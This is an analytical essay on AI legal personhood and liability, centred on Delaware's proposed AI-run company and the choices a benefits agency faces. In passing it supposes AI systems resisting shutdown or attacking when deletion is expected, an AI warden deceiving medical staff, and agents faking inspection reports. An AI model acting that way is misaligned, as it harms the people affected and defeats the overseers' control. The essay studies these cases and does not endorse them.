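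Such companies could also outcompete businesses run by people. A human manager who considers breaking the law has to weigh the expected profit against the fine and the chance of prison. An AI-run company risks only a fine or closure, and closure hardly matters if a copy can carry on the business. Some markets would then reward the company most willing to break the law. This is a serious threat to human control even if no AI system is conscious or hostile.

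The slippery slope is a separate claim, that each right makes the next one more likely. Suppose an AI system that could make contracts would need to win four more decisions to gain the full rights of a person, each with a 30% chance. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it wins all four is

0.3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.8%.

If each victory raises the chance of the next to 80%, the figure is

0.3 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 15%.

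The figures are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how much one right helps its holder to win another.

The history of companies supports both sides. American companies started with rights to property and contracts, and in 2010 the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision let them spend unlimited sums on independent election advertising. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers corporate rights the best legal comparison for robot rights, and thinks they have mainly given capital more political power at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. On the other hand, companies still almost never have the vote, even after several centuries.

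Judges have shown little support for going further, according to Alexander and colleagues, who cite Banteka's study of American cases. However, AI companies are already testing related arguments in court. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by a mother whose fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 the judge did not accept this argument.

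Lawmakers therefore seem able to give AI systems some rights without eventually giving them the vote, but some rights are riskier than others. A right to fund election campaigns could do much more to help an AI system win the vote than a right to sell translations, so lawmakers should be most careful to withhold it. This may be difficult in America, where companies already have that right. But Citizens United treated companies partly as associations of citizens, so a court might not extend the ruling to a company with no people in it.

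Hoel and Aguirre want a person in control of every company, but Markovic says they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill that role in name only. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" AI, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it rights would wrong nobody. That might settle the moral question, but an unconscious system with goals could still have a reason to resist deletion.

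Their rule about human control also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's argument. If the person in charge can take all the company's money, the AI system gains nothing from trade. A compromise would let the person veto contracts and stop dangerous projects but not take the system's savings. The system would then still gain from trade, though less than under full independence.

### Duties without settling consciousness

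In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think lawmakers can assign rights and duties without deciding whether AI is conscious. Like Kurki, they see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can take apart, but they put more weight on how freely a society can rearrange it. They would ask which obligations are useful for a particular system in a particular setting. For example, a state could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

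Leibo and colleagues imagine a program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it harms someone, the victim cannot find a person to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can "arrest" the ship and sell it to pay the claim. The court can do this without believing that the ship is conscious. It could likewise seize the program's money or arrest its software.

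For this to work, the court has to be able to find the program and tell it apart from others, which Leibo and colleagues call addressability. Unlike a ship, a program could have copies in ten countries at once, and arresting one would leave nine running. Money may be easier to seize if it is in a bank that obeys the court. The state would therefore need a register of AI agents before any harm occurred, and banks would have to refuse accounts to unregistered ones. Hoel and Aguirre want a register that would give each agent an identifier, like a licence plate, linked to a human supervisor. People who disagree about AI personhood could still build such a register together.

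The law can also protect something because of what it means to people. Since 2017, New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, partly because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues wonder whether a family might one day feel a similar duty towards an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. Such attachment is a risky basis for rights, because a company could design a product to create it and then profit from it, a kind of design that Leibo and colleagues also warn about.

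Their approach works better for duties than for protections. A society can try out a duty to pay damages and drop it if it proves useless. But usefulness to those who already have rights is a poor guide to who else should have them. If an AI system could suffer, people might find it useful to ignore its suffering, just as slave-owning societies found it useful to deny that the people they enslaved were persons.

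### Can a state switch off a system that has rights?

Many people who work on AI safety fear that rights would protect a dangerous system from shutdown. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who have raised this concern. Alexander and Simon reply that rights do not make anyone immune from state power. For example, police can hold a suspect before trial even though the suspect has a right to liberty.

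Alexander and Simon's answer relies on the difference between an off-switch and a kill switch. An off-switch pauses a system and stores its current state and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that someone can restart it later. A kill switch deletes it permanently. They conclude that American law could require an off-switch in every advanced AI system, even if it recognised those systems as natural persons with a right to go on existing. Safety reviews would then determine whether a system could run. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They do not propose such rights for current systems, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would merit them.

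If officials had to hold a hearing first, they could not stop a system as quickly as the British institute did in July. The law should let them pause it at once and hold the hearing afterwards, with a deadline so that the pause does not become permanent. Officials also have to be able to shut down every copy, which is another reason to withhold the right to reproduce.

Alexander and Simon argue that filling in forms to pause a cooperative system may be easier than fighting one that resists because it expects deletion. The trade model supports this up to a point. Suppose that in each round officials have a 1 in 10 chance of permanently shutting down an AI system that has done nothing wrong. Each round then keeps only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the value of the one before, and the value of trade falls from 30 to

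3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8.

That is barely more than the 15 the system could expect from an attack with a 20% chance of success. If fair procedures reduce the risk of a wrongful shutdown to 1 in 100, trade is worth about 27.5 to the system. If a reliable off-switch halves the attack's chance of success, the attack is worth only 5. The safest shutdown power is therefore one that works every time but that officials cannot use arbitrarily.

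The rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems would mainly restrict private owners. A company could no longer delete an AI system at will, because the system could sue, but the state could keep a legal power to suspend it. The right to sue would make each shutdown easier to challenge and probably slower. A benefits office that hired such a system could avoid most of the delay by keeping the right to cut off the system's access to claim files and payments at any moment. Cutting off access would stop the system from refusing any more claims, and a court could decide later whether to switch it off.

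## Who pays when a company run by an AI causes harm?

People harmed by a faulty AI system need compensation from someone with money, and cutting off the system doesn't provide it. A company run by an AI agent could pay them, because it can own money and appear in court. But its owners could also keep the profits and leave the company with no money to pay its victims. This risk comes largely from limited liability, the rule that an entity's owners lose no more than they put into it. If an investor puts $10,000 into a company that ends up owing $1 million, the investor loses $10,000 and the creditors lose the other $990,000.

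Delaware may now offer limited liability to the owners of companies that an AI agent manages. Owners of companies run by people already have this protection, and those companies run out of money too. The maker of the Character.AI chatbot was in bankruptcy by October 2026, when Delaware and other states filed a notice calling for protections for children (State of Delaware News, *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026).

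### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In June 2026 Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, published a draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). As of December 2026, no AIC exists. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it includes a tax.

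An AIC could go into any lawful business except banking. Its AI agent would run the company without routine human supervision, and could sign contracts, buy property and pay suppliers. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action. A reporter asked the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world.

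Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. The member chooses the AI agent, can modify or replace it, and can close the company at any time. If the agent stops working, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business until then. Only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name, although some descriptions of the plan suggest that the agent could. An AIC that loses its member has to close, so the draft rules out Bayern's company with no members. A similar scheme might be lawful even in states that deny personhood to AI, because the legal person would be the company.

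The draft is inconsistent about who may own an AIC. One chapter allows the member to be an individual, but the chapter on applications accepts only entities organised under Delaware law. An individual who wanted to own an AIC would therefore have to form an ordinary Delaware company first and make it the member, which would put two layers of limited liability between the individual and anyone the AIC harmed.

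At first, AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, which lets businesses try something new for a limited time under supervision. An applicant would describe the business and its risks, plan how to wind it up, and swear that the applicant could terminate the AI agent. It could also ask for exemptions from particular state laws, though any agency that enforces one of those laws could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months. Delaware's Secretary of State could suspend a company immediately. For keeping humans in control, this is much better than allowing an AI-run company that nobody can correct.

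An AIC could do business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities. A benefits office could hire an AIC, because government agencies count as entities, but the man with the bad back could not be its customer. Before any deal, the AIC would have to tell the other side that the test was temporary, that the state did not endorse it and that the AIC's owner had a liability shield. A claimant the AIC wrongly refused would get no such warning and no chance to turn the deal down.

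### What the owner would owe

Suppose an AIC manages the boiler in a block of flats. A sensor fails, the AI agent ignores the strange readings, and carbon monoxide poisons a tenant, whose injuries cost $1 million. The landlord did nothing wrong, so the tenant sues the AIC.

A tenant harmed by the company first has to show that it did something wrong, which may be difficult when no person made the decision. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, so the usual rule may not work for software that the law regards as incapable of wrongdoing. Delaware's draft sensibly presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent has or could derive, and that the agent intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The tenant would therefore not have to prove what went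 on inside the model.

Collecting the money is harder, because only the AIC is liable for its debts. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the accident, the tenant cannot make the member pay by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. The member must pay if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. None of these exceptions covers a broken sensor.

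The member must also keep the company adequately capitalised, and the definition of that phrase may remove the member's protection from the company's debts. The company's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set. If the boiler company has $10,000 when it comes to owe the tenant $1 million, it is short by $990,000 plus the minimum, and the member must "make additional capital contributions as necessary". A creditor can enforce this duty, so the draft, read literally, would let the tenant recover everything from the member. However, another clause protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. Judges would have to decide which clause prevails, and therefore whether the member loses $10,000 or $1 million.

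Even on the reading that favours the tenant, she can collect only what the member has. An applicant must prove at the start that it has enough capital, but nobody has to keep it funded afterwards, and insurance is optional. If the AIC fails, its annual tax of $1,000 is the first debt to be paid, so Delaware would take that much of the $10,000 before the tenant got anything.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). He is right if the shield overrides the duty to add capital. If the duty overrides the shield, the member is worse off than the owner of an ordinary limited liability company, and few businesses would have a reason to apply.

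### Delaware's case and its critics

The main public defence of the plan was a July commentary for Fortune, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). John Nay runs an AI company called Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a legal identity would make an AI agent's conduct traceable and give victims "a defined target" for their claims. They also say that AI agents can already trade with each other, and that if the United States doesn't provide a supervised place for this trade, it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

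Having a defined company to sue helps victims only if that company can pay. An owner who uses an AI agent directly can also be sued, and usually has more money. The argument about moving offshore is partly right, since honest businesses may prefer clear rules and a respected court. But an owner who wants to escape debts can still register abroad, and has little reason to join a scheme with audits. The sandbox would therefore attract mainly the owners who worry its designers least. It could still produce useful evidence about the mistakes AI-run companies make, if Delaware published it.

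The draft would keep much of that evidence secret. Records that companies submit to the sandbox's officials would be confidential and would not count as public records. The public could see each company's name, owner and stated purpose, and the committee in charge would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Patrick Callahan, who led the group that drafted the bill, had promised a sandbox with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets and customers' data, but they do not justify secrecy about an accident that injured someone, which the state could describe without publishing the company's code.

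In *Delaware AIC*, Stan (2026) objects that Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the scheme, promoted it together with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm that is building it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the rules for industry. Patibanda-Sanchez formed the group that worked out a possible structure for the sandbox, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). She would chair the committee that admits companies, sets their minimum capital and hears complaints about them. Its ten voting members would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, but seven of the ten votes would belong to her and to people whom she or the governor had appointed and could dismiss. Nobody could challenge an admission under the state's Administrative Procedures Act.

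Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This gives the official who sets the minimum capital a reason to keep it low, since a low minimum would attract more companies, but it doesn't show that anyone has acted improperly.

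On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the role of industry. He warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. The headline of his news release, which Targeted News Service carried, mentioned "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Democrats take control of the House in January and Robert Garcia will replace Comer as chair (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*), so it is unclear how far the investigation will go.

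Meyer's office answered that it was reviewing the letter. Delaware's officials had already given more general answers. Callahan told the June meeting that companies were using AI agents anyway, and that nobody was clearly accountable when things went wrong. Patibanda-Sanchez said a test was meant to avoid adopting the new kind of company without knowing what would happen. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez stress that the state can shut a company down and that capital is "tied to liability". These are reasonable answers to the charge of recklessness, but they don't address the conflict of interest, which Delaware could reduce by having someone outside the Secretary's office set the minimum capital.

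### Splitting one company into a hundred

Limited liability creates worse incentives once there are many AI-run companies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still have good reason to prevent harm. His first concern is that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with very little money.

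Suppose a firm with $1 million of capital manages boilers in 100 buildings. If one boiler poisons a tenant and she is owed $1 million, the firm can pay her in full. The owner then splits the firm into 100 AI-run companies, one per building, with $10,000 each. The boilers and total capital are the same, but the company at fault can now pay only 1% of her claim, while the other 99 companies keep their money.

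| | One tenant poisoned, $1 million of harm | A tenant poisoned in every building, $100 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with $1 million | Pays 100% | Pays 1% |
| 100 companies with $10,000 each | Pay 1% | Pay 1% |

An owner can benefit without going this far. If twenty companies had five buildings each, every company would have $50,000, so the one at fault would pay 5%. Zucca also finds that an owner keeps most of the protection when each company covers a few units of activity.

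Splitting also changes how careful the owner is. A company with capital *K* that might cause harm *H* saves, by reducing the yearly chance of that harm by *d*, an average of

*d* × (the smaller of *K* and *H*).

Suppose each boiler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning someone in a given year, and a $20 sensor check would halve it. The check prevents $50 of harm a year on average, so it is worth doing. The single firm would save almost $50, so it would pay for the check. A company with $10,000 would save 50 cents, so an owner who cared only about money would skip it. Reputation or conscience might change the owner's mind, but a company that can close and reopen under another name has little reputation to lose.

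The sandbox would make such splitting difficult, because an owner has to apply separately for each business it wants to test, and the committee would presumably notice if one owner kept applying to test boiler companies. But Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into ordinary law if the test goes well. If creating one then became as easy as creating a limited liability company, owners could split their businesses without the committee's scrutiny and still keep the liability shield.

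### One fault in every boiler

The right-hand column of the table shows a problem that arises whether the owner has one company or a hundred. If all 100 companies run on the same model, and an update makes it ignore failed sensors, tenants in every building are at risk on the same cold night, and there is $1 million to cover $100 million of harm.

Zucca argues that shared faults like this make the developer's incentives more important than the owners'. Only the developer can fix the model, yet under current rules it bears a small part of the harm its defects cause. He compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors, and so has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators in America and Europe generally required the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk. With AI, the risk falls on the victims, who never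 agreed to take it on and cannot price it.

A share of 5% would do little here. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing the boiler defect, and a test costing $5 million would find and remove it. The test prevents $10 million of harm on average. The boiler companies can pay $1 million, which leaves $99 million unpaid. If the developer has to cover 5% of that, the test saves it

0.1 × 0.05 × $99 million ≈ $0.5 million,

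so it does not run the test. It would do so only if it had to cover more than half of the unpaid harm. A $9 million test would also be worth running, but the developer's share would have to exceed 90%. Nobody knows in advance what the next useful test will cost, so the share has to be close to 100% for the developer to run every test that is worth its price. This is roughly Zucca's conclusion. He adds that if outsiders cannot observe the developer's safety work, it should bear the full harm.

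Failures might spread even without a shared defect, because companies see what their competitors get away with. If one boiler company's agent files inspection reports without inspecting anything, and landlords accept them, other agents may learn to do the same. A victim might then struggle to show that any particular developer's model was defective, and an insurer that treated each company as a separate risk would charge too little.

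### Hiding behind an artificial person

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making AI systems legal persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), written while the European Parliament was considering electronic persons. They accept that a legislature can do this, but argue that people would use artificial persons to escape the consequences of their own conduct. The artificial persons might also violate people's rights, and the law would have no good way to hold them to account, because they might own nothing and have no fear of punishment. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant judge that these harms outweigh any moral interest that legal personhood might protect.

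The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how effectively a separate legal personality can shield those who create it. Governments set up the council as a legal person in its own right, and it bought tin to support the price. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal brokers about £900 million. Everyone knew which governments had created it, and they could easily have paid. But in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that they were not liable for the council's debts, and the creditors eventually settled for about a fifth of what they were owed.

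Delaware's draft partly answers the objection. The state would know who owned each AIC, the owner could not use it for fraud, and the agent's records would show what it had done. This could even improve accountability if the alternative were an anonymous program that nobody could find. But the draft does not answer the basic complaint, because owners would join to gain a liability shield, as Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware.

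An AIC also would not give the AI system itself much reason to keep the peace, because the member can take out any profit above the required capital. Some defenders of AI rights hope that property would give AI systems such a reason.

### Making someone pay

Courts could make the company's owner pay, but American judges are reluctant to do this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had run over a pedestrian in New York. Its owner had divided his taxis among ten companies with two each, and every taxi carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that the company's lack of money did not by itself make him personally liable, and that the legislature could raise the required insurance if it was too low. An injured person who relies on the courts may therefore wait years and still lose. Delaware's draft could make it harder to hold owners liable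 by excluding two of the usual arguments whenever the AIC was adequately capitalised.

A legislature could instead make owners liable by statute for injuries to people who never agreed to deal with the company. A sleeping tenant has no chance to read the AIC's warning and ask for a guarantee or a lower price, as a landlord can. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made a similar proposal for all companies in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). An AIC has only one member, so it largely avoids the common objection that courts would have to chase thousands of shareholders who are always buying and selling. The rule would have to extend to whoever controls the member, because otherwise owners would put a company with no money between themselves and the AIC.

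Compulsory insurance deals well with single accidents. If each of the 100 boiler companies must buy $1 million of cover, splitting no longer harms the tenant. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a claim each year, the fair premium is $100 a year, which a company with $10,000 can easily afford. Insurance can also restore the incentive to be careful. If an insurer can verify the $20 sensor check, it could cut the premium to $50, leaving the company $30 better off.

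Shared faults are much harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings for $1 million each. If accidents are independent and it expects one claim a year, $5 million will pay every claim in all but about one year in 1,700. If a single fault strikes all the buildings at once, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in one go, and $5 million would pay only 0.05% of that. An insurer that understood this would exclude shared faults, cap its total payments or charge far more.

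A minimum capital requirement is simple and gives the owner something to lose. But requiring $1 million for each boiler company would tie up $100 million to cover accidents that cost $10,000 a year on average. If the requirement were low, owners would have more reason to split a business into many companies to limit what victims could claim. Zucca would therefore add together the liability of all companies under common control, so that the tenant could claim against the whole $1 million even if the owner had divided it among several companies. Courts would need to know who controls each company, which Delaware's register would partly show.

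The way regulators calculate required capital also affects whether firms are rewarded for preventing harm. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A firm whose only risk was a shared fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year could meet that standard while holding no capital against the fault. Halving the chance would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year across the 10,000 buildings, but would not lower the firm's required capital. Zucca wants regulators to judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention, as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

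That leaves developer liability as the main remedy for shared faults. It puts the cost on the company best able to prevent them, and Zucca would also make developers hold capital to pay. But a developer should not pay for an accident the owner caused by giving the agent bad instructions or switching off an alarm. Some open models also come from developers with little money, or from countries where a tenant could not enforce a judgment. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business that lost money through an AI-run company's bad decisions could not use it.

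Full liability might also keep small developers out of the market or discourage useful models. Liability is partly meant to keep models off the market, since a model that causes more harm than it is worth should not be on sale. The concern is stronger for models that mostly benefit the public, because the developer would pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit. A government could openly subsidise such models, which would be fairer than leaving accident victims to bear the cost.

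For Delaware, the most useful combination would be compulsory insurance for ordinary accidents, an owner who pays whatever the insurance does not cover, and a developer who pays for defects in the model. Some accidents would still cost more than the owner, the insurer and the developer could pay together. The committee already has to ask each applicant what risks its business poses to outsiders. It could also ask who would pay for the worst plausible accident, and reject an AI-run nuclear plant, or 10,000 boilers run by one model, if nobody could pay.

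## How do the three options compare on one public task?

A benefits agency can do as much damage as a faulty boiler model, but the damage is spread in small amounts over many people. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error deprives someone of £1,000. The agency then makes 20,000 errors a year and does £20 million of harm. We use the same 2% rate for all three options to show which differences come from the arrangement alone, although in reality officials and software would make different numbers of mistakes.

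### Software, officials or an AI-run company

Under the capability option, software decides every claim within minutes and the ministry answers for the results. The minister can order the software to stop, but she may hesitate if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, because about 2,700 undecided claims would then pile up every day.

Claimants have to find most of the errors themselves. If one in five of the people who lose money appeals and wins, the ministry repays £4 million. The other 16,000 people lose £16 million, which the ministry could easily have paid. Software's mistakes are easier to trace because it tends to repeat them in every similar case, while officials' mistakes are more scattered. Once someone discovers that the software misreads letters from a certain hospital, the agency can search its records and repay everyone affected.

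*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest this, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque output. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that ordinary administrative and legal procedures cannot repair such a failure. That conclusion is too strong, since Australia did refund the Robodebt money, though years late.

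Under the separation option, software reads the file and an official decides. If she spends ten minutes on each claim, the agency needs about 167,000 hours of work a year, or roughly 105 full-time officials, who cost £5 million at £30 an hour. If the ministry pays for only 80, they decide 768,000 claims and leave 232,000 people waiting at the end of the year. This backlog is the option's main weakness, and it is a problem of funding more than principle.

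The officials also make it easier to switch the software off. If reading a file without it takes 40 minutes, 105 officials can still decide a quarter of the claims, starting with the most urgent. The official who signed a refusal can explain it, and her manager can discipline her if she was careless, though the ministry still pays for her mistakes.

The main reason to employ officials is to catch the software's errors, and a fixed error rate leaves this out. If they caught 30% of those errors, they would prevent £6 million of harm a year at a cost of £5 million, a net gain of £1 million. That gain could easily be lost, because people often miss errors in advice that is usually right and sometimes reject good advice. If officials wrongly turned down just 1,000 of the 980,000 claims the software had got right, they would cancel the gain.

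Under the personhood option, the agency hires an AI-run company that decides the claims in its own name and holds £5 million. Decisions again take minutes. The agency can cut off the company's access to the files, and a court or the owner can close the company. Claimants may find it harder than before to get an explanation, because freedom of information laws often cover public bodies but not their contractors.

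If all 20,000 people sue, the company can pay each of them £250. Each loses the remaining £750, or £15 million in total, unless the state guarantees the company's debts. If the company pays claims in full in the order people sue, the first 5,000 are paid and the other 15,000 get nothing. At this rate of error, the company's money lasts three months.

With a guarantee, every successful claimant gets £1,000, and taxpayers pay £15 million instead of the £20 million they would owe if the ministry ran the software. Even that saving is doubtful, because the company's £5 million probably came from the fees the agency paid it.

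The company also has little reason to improve. Halving its errors would prevent £10 million of harm but save it nothing, because it would still owe more than it has. It saves money only if errors fall below 5,000. If only one victim in five sues, the company owes £4 million and looks solvent, so a regulator who checked only whether it paid its debts would conclude that £5 million was enough.

| Test | Question | Capability | Separation | Personhood |
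|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Who decides, and how fast? | Software, in minutes | An official, in ten minutes after a queue | An AI-run company, in minutes |
| Human control | Who can stop the system? | The minister, if she has staff to take over | The agency, which then works more slowly | The agency can cut off access, and the owner or a court can close the company |
| Accountability | Who finds the errors? | Mostly claimants | Officials find some, claimants others | Mostly claimants |
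| Accountability | Who explains them? | The ministry, if it kept good records | The official who signed | The company, if its contract requires it |
| Accountability | Who pays? | The ministry, up to £20 million | The ministry, up to £20 million | The company pays up to £5 million, and claimants or the state bear £15 million |

The capability option does best on capacity, and separation does best on control and explanation. This agency could get everything personhood offers by buying the software and requiring the supplier to leave a £5 million deposit. The better arguments for personhood concern AI systems with their own goals, which might avoid conflict if they had something to lose. A benefits office is a poor place to test those arguments, because claimants would suffer if the arguments proved wrong.

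### When the agency can lock people up

Suppose the agency instead decides 10,000 times a year whether to detain someone, and again gets 2% wrong. It wrongly locks up 200 people. If each appeal takes 30 days, they lose a total of 6,000 days of freedom, which money can't restore.

Speed matters much less here, except in finding people who should be free. Software could check every file each morning for people held past their legal time limit and alert an official to release them. Using AI as widely as possible for this carries little danger, but using it to decide whom to lock up removes the guards and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. The possibility that they will refuse is one of the ways citizens hold some power over the state.

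A guarantee from the treasury does not solve the problem either. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical American prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and his eyesight is permanently damaged.

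The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue the agent, because the law does not count it as a person, or the medical staff, because the agent had deceived them. The state itself is immune in this example, so he would receive no damages.

This is probably the best case for making a government's AI a legal person, since the prisoner would at least have someone to sue. But a defendant with no money could not compensate him, and the state can solve the problem more directly by waiving its immunity so that he can sue it instead. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its lawless AI agents, although neither kind of lawsuit would restore the prisoner's sight.

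Detention therefore requires at least the separation option. An official should decide each case on the original evidence and sign again at short intervals. If nobody signs, the person should normally go free. With 10,000 cases instead of a million, spending an hour on each would cost only £300,000 a year at the same wage. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest going further and barring AI altogether from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum. A ban may be more than is needed if the software only checks dates and finds documents, but it is much easier to enforce than a rule about how heavily a judge may rely on a recommendation.

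### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would let AI do government jobs like the warden's, but only if it is "law-following." Developers would build such an agent to refuse unlawful orders and to carry out lawful ones only by lawful means. O'Keefe and colleagues call the opposite an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor", with duties but no rights. Young children are in roughly the opposite position, with legal protection but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. We would still blame the murderer, but it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract the blade. They admit that the main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

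*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hands a new company over to a team of AI agents and stops supervising them. Each thing those agents do either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever they really are and whatever the law calls them.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read the statute itself. Under their proposal, a government would test how reliably an AI agent follows the law before giving it a job, and courts could set aside orders issued by an agent willing to break the law for whoever it serves.

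The proposal fixes one of the worst weaknesses of the capability option, which is that when software replaces officials, it may never refuse anything. For instance, an agent that had read the benefits law might have refused to raise the Robodebt debts.

It does much less about ordinary mistakes. An agent that relies on the wrong tax record is trying to apply the law correctly, so most of the 20,000 errors would probably remain. It also doesn't provide anyone who can be held responsible for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law and answer for their own violations. A human agent who breaks the law can lose savings, a career and perhaps liberty. An AI agent without rights has none of these to lose, so only the duty to obey the law carries over.

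More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants feared that blaming the agent would distract attention from its developers. Others thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair trial might require giving the agent a lawyer, an appeal and the chance to raise a defence. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept this point and expect such agents to need a few rights, though far fewer than most legal persons have.

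For a government's own AI, a court can more simply judge the ministry's decision, as the Australian court did, and leave the agent out of the case. The duty to follow the law then works as a standard that the ministry's software has to meet, much as brakes have to meet a standard.

A different worry at the workshop was that software might follow the law too strictly. Suppose a rule gives claimants 30 days to return a form, and officials have always accepted it on day 31. If 1% of claimants are a day late, an agent that applied the rule exactly would turn away 10,000 people a year, which the legislature may never have wanted. The legislature could tell the agent to copy the officials' leniency, but someone would then have to write down which rules the state does not intend to enforce as written, and ministers would be reluctant to do that in public.

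The workshop also considered a proposed test of carelessness for AI agents, under which an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same kind of work. Suppose software decides 900,000 claims and gets 2% wrong, while officials decide 100,000 and get 4% wrong. The combined error rate is 2.2%, so the software passes and its 18,000 victims cannot complain of carelessness. The test may be sensible for judging software, but it is a bad way to decide who gets their money back, because a benefits agency should repay a wrongly refused claimant whether or not anyone was careless.

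Even so, the case for law-following AI is stronger in government than in business. Few at the workshop disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human ones. If damages cannot deter these AI agents, the government has to prevent more of their unlawful acts in advance.

### Four powers instead of three

An agent that follows the law will also follow a bad law, and a ministry can still become dependent on it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues address this dependence. They treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises. A system counts as a power if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. The benefits agency's software meets that standard, even if the law gives it no status.

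Each power should be able to check the others. The state can pass laws, ban a system or use a kill switch. Companies can limit what their models can do. People can refuse to use a system or trick it. AI can check the state, for instance by acting faster than regulators can respond, but that is also a danger.

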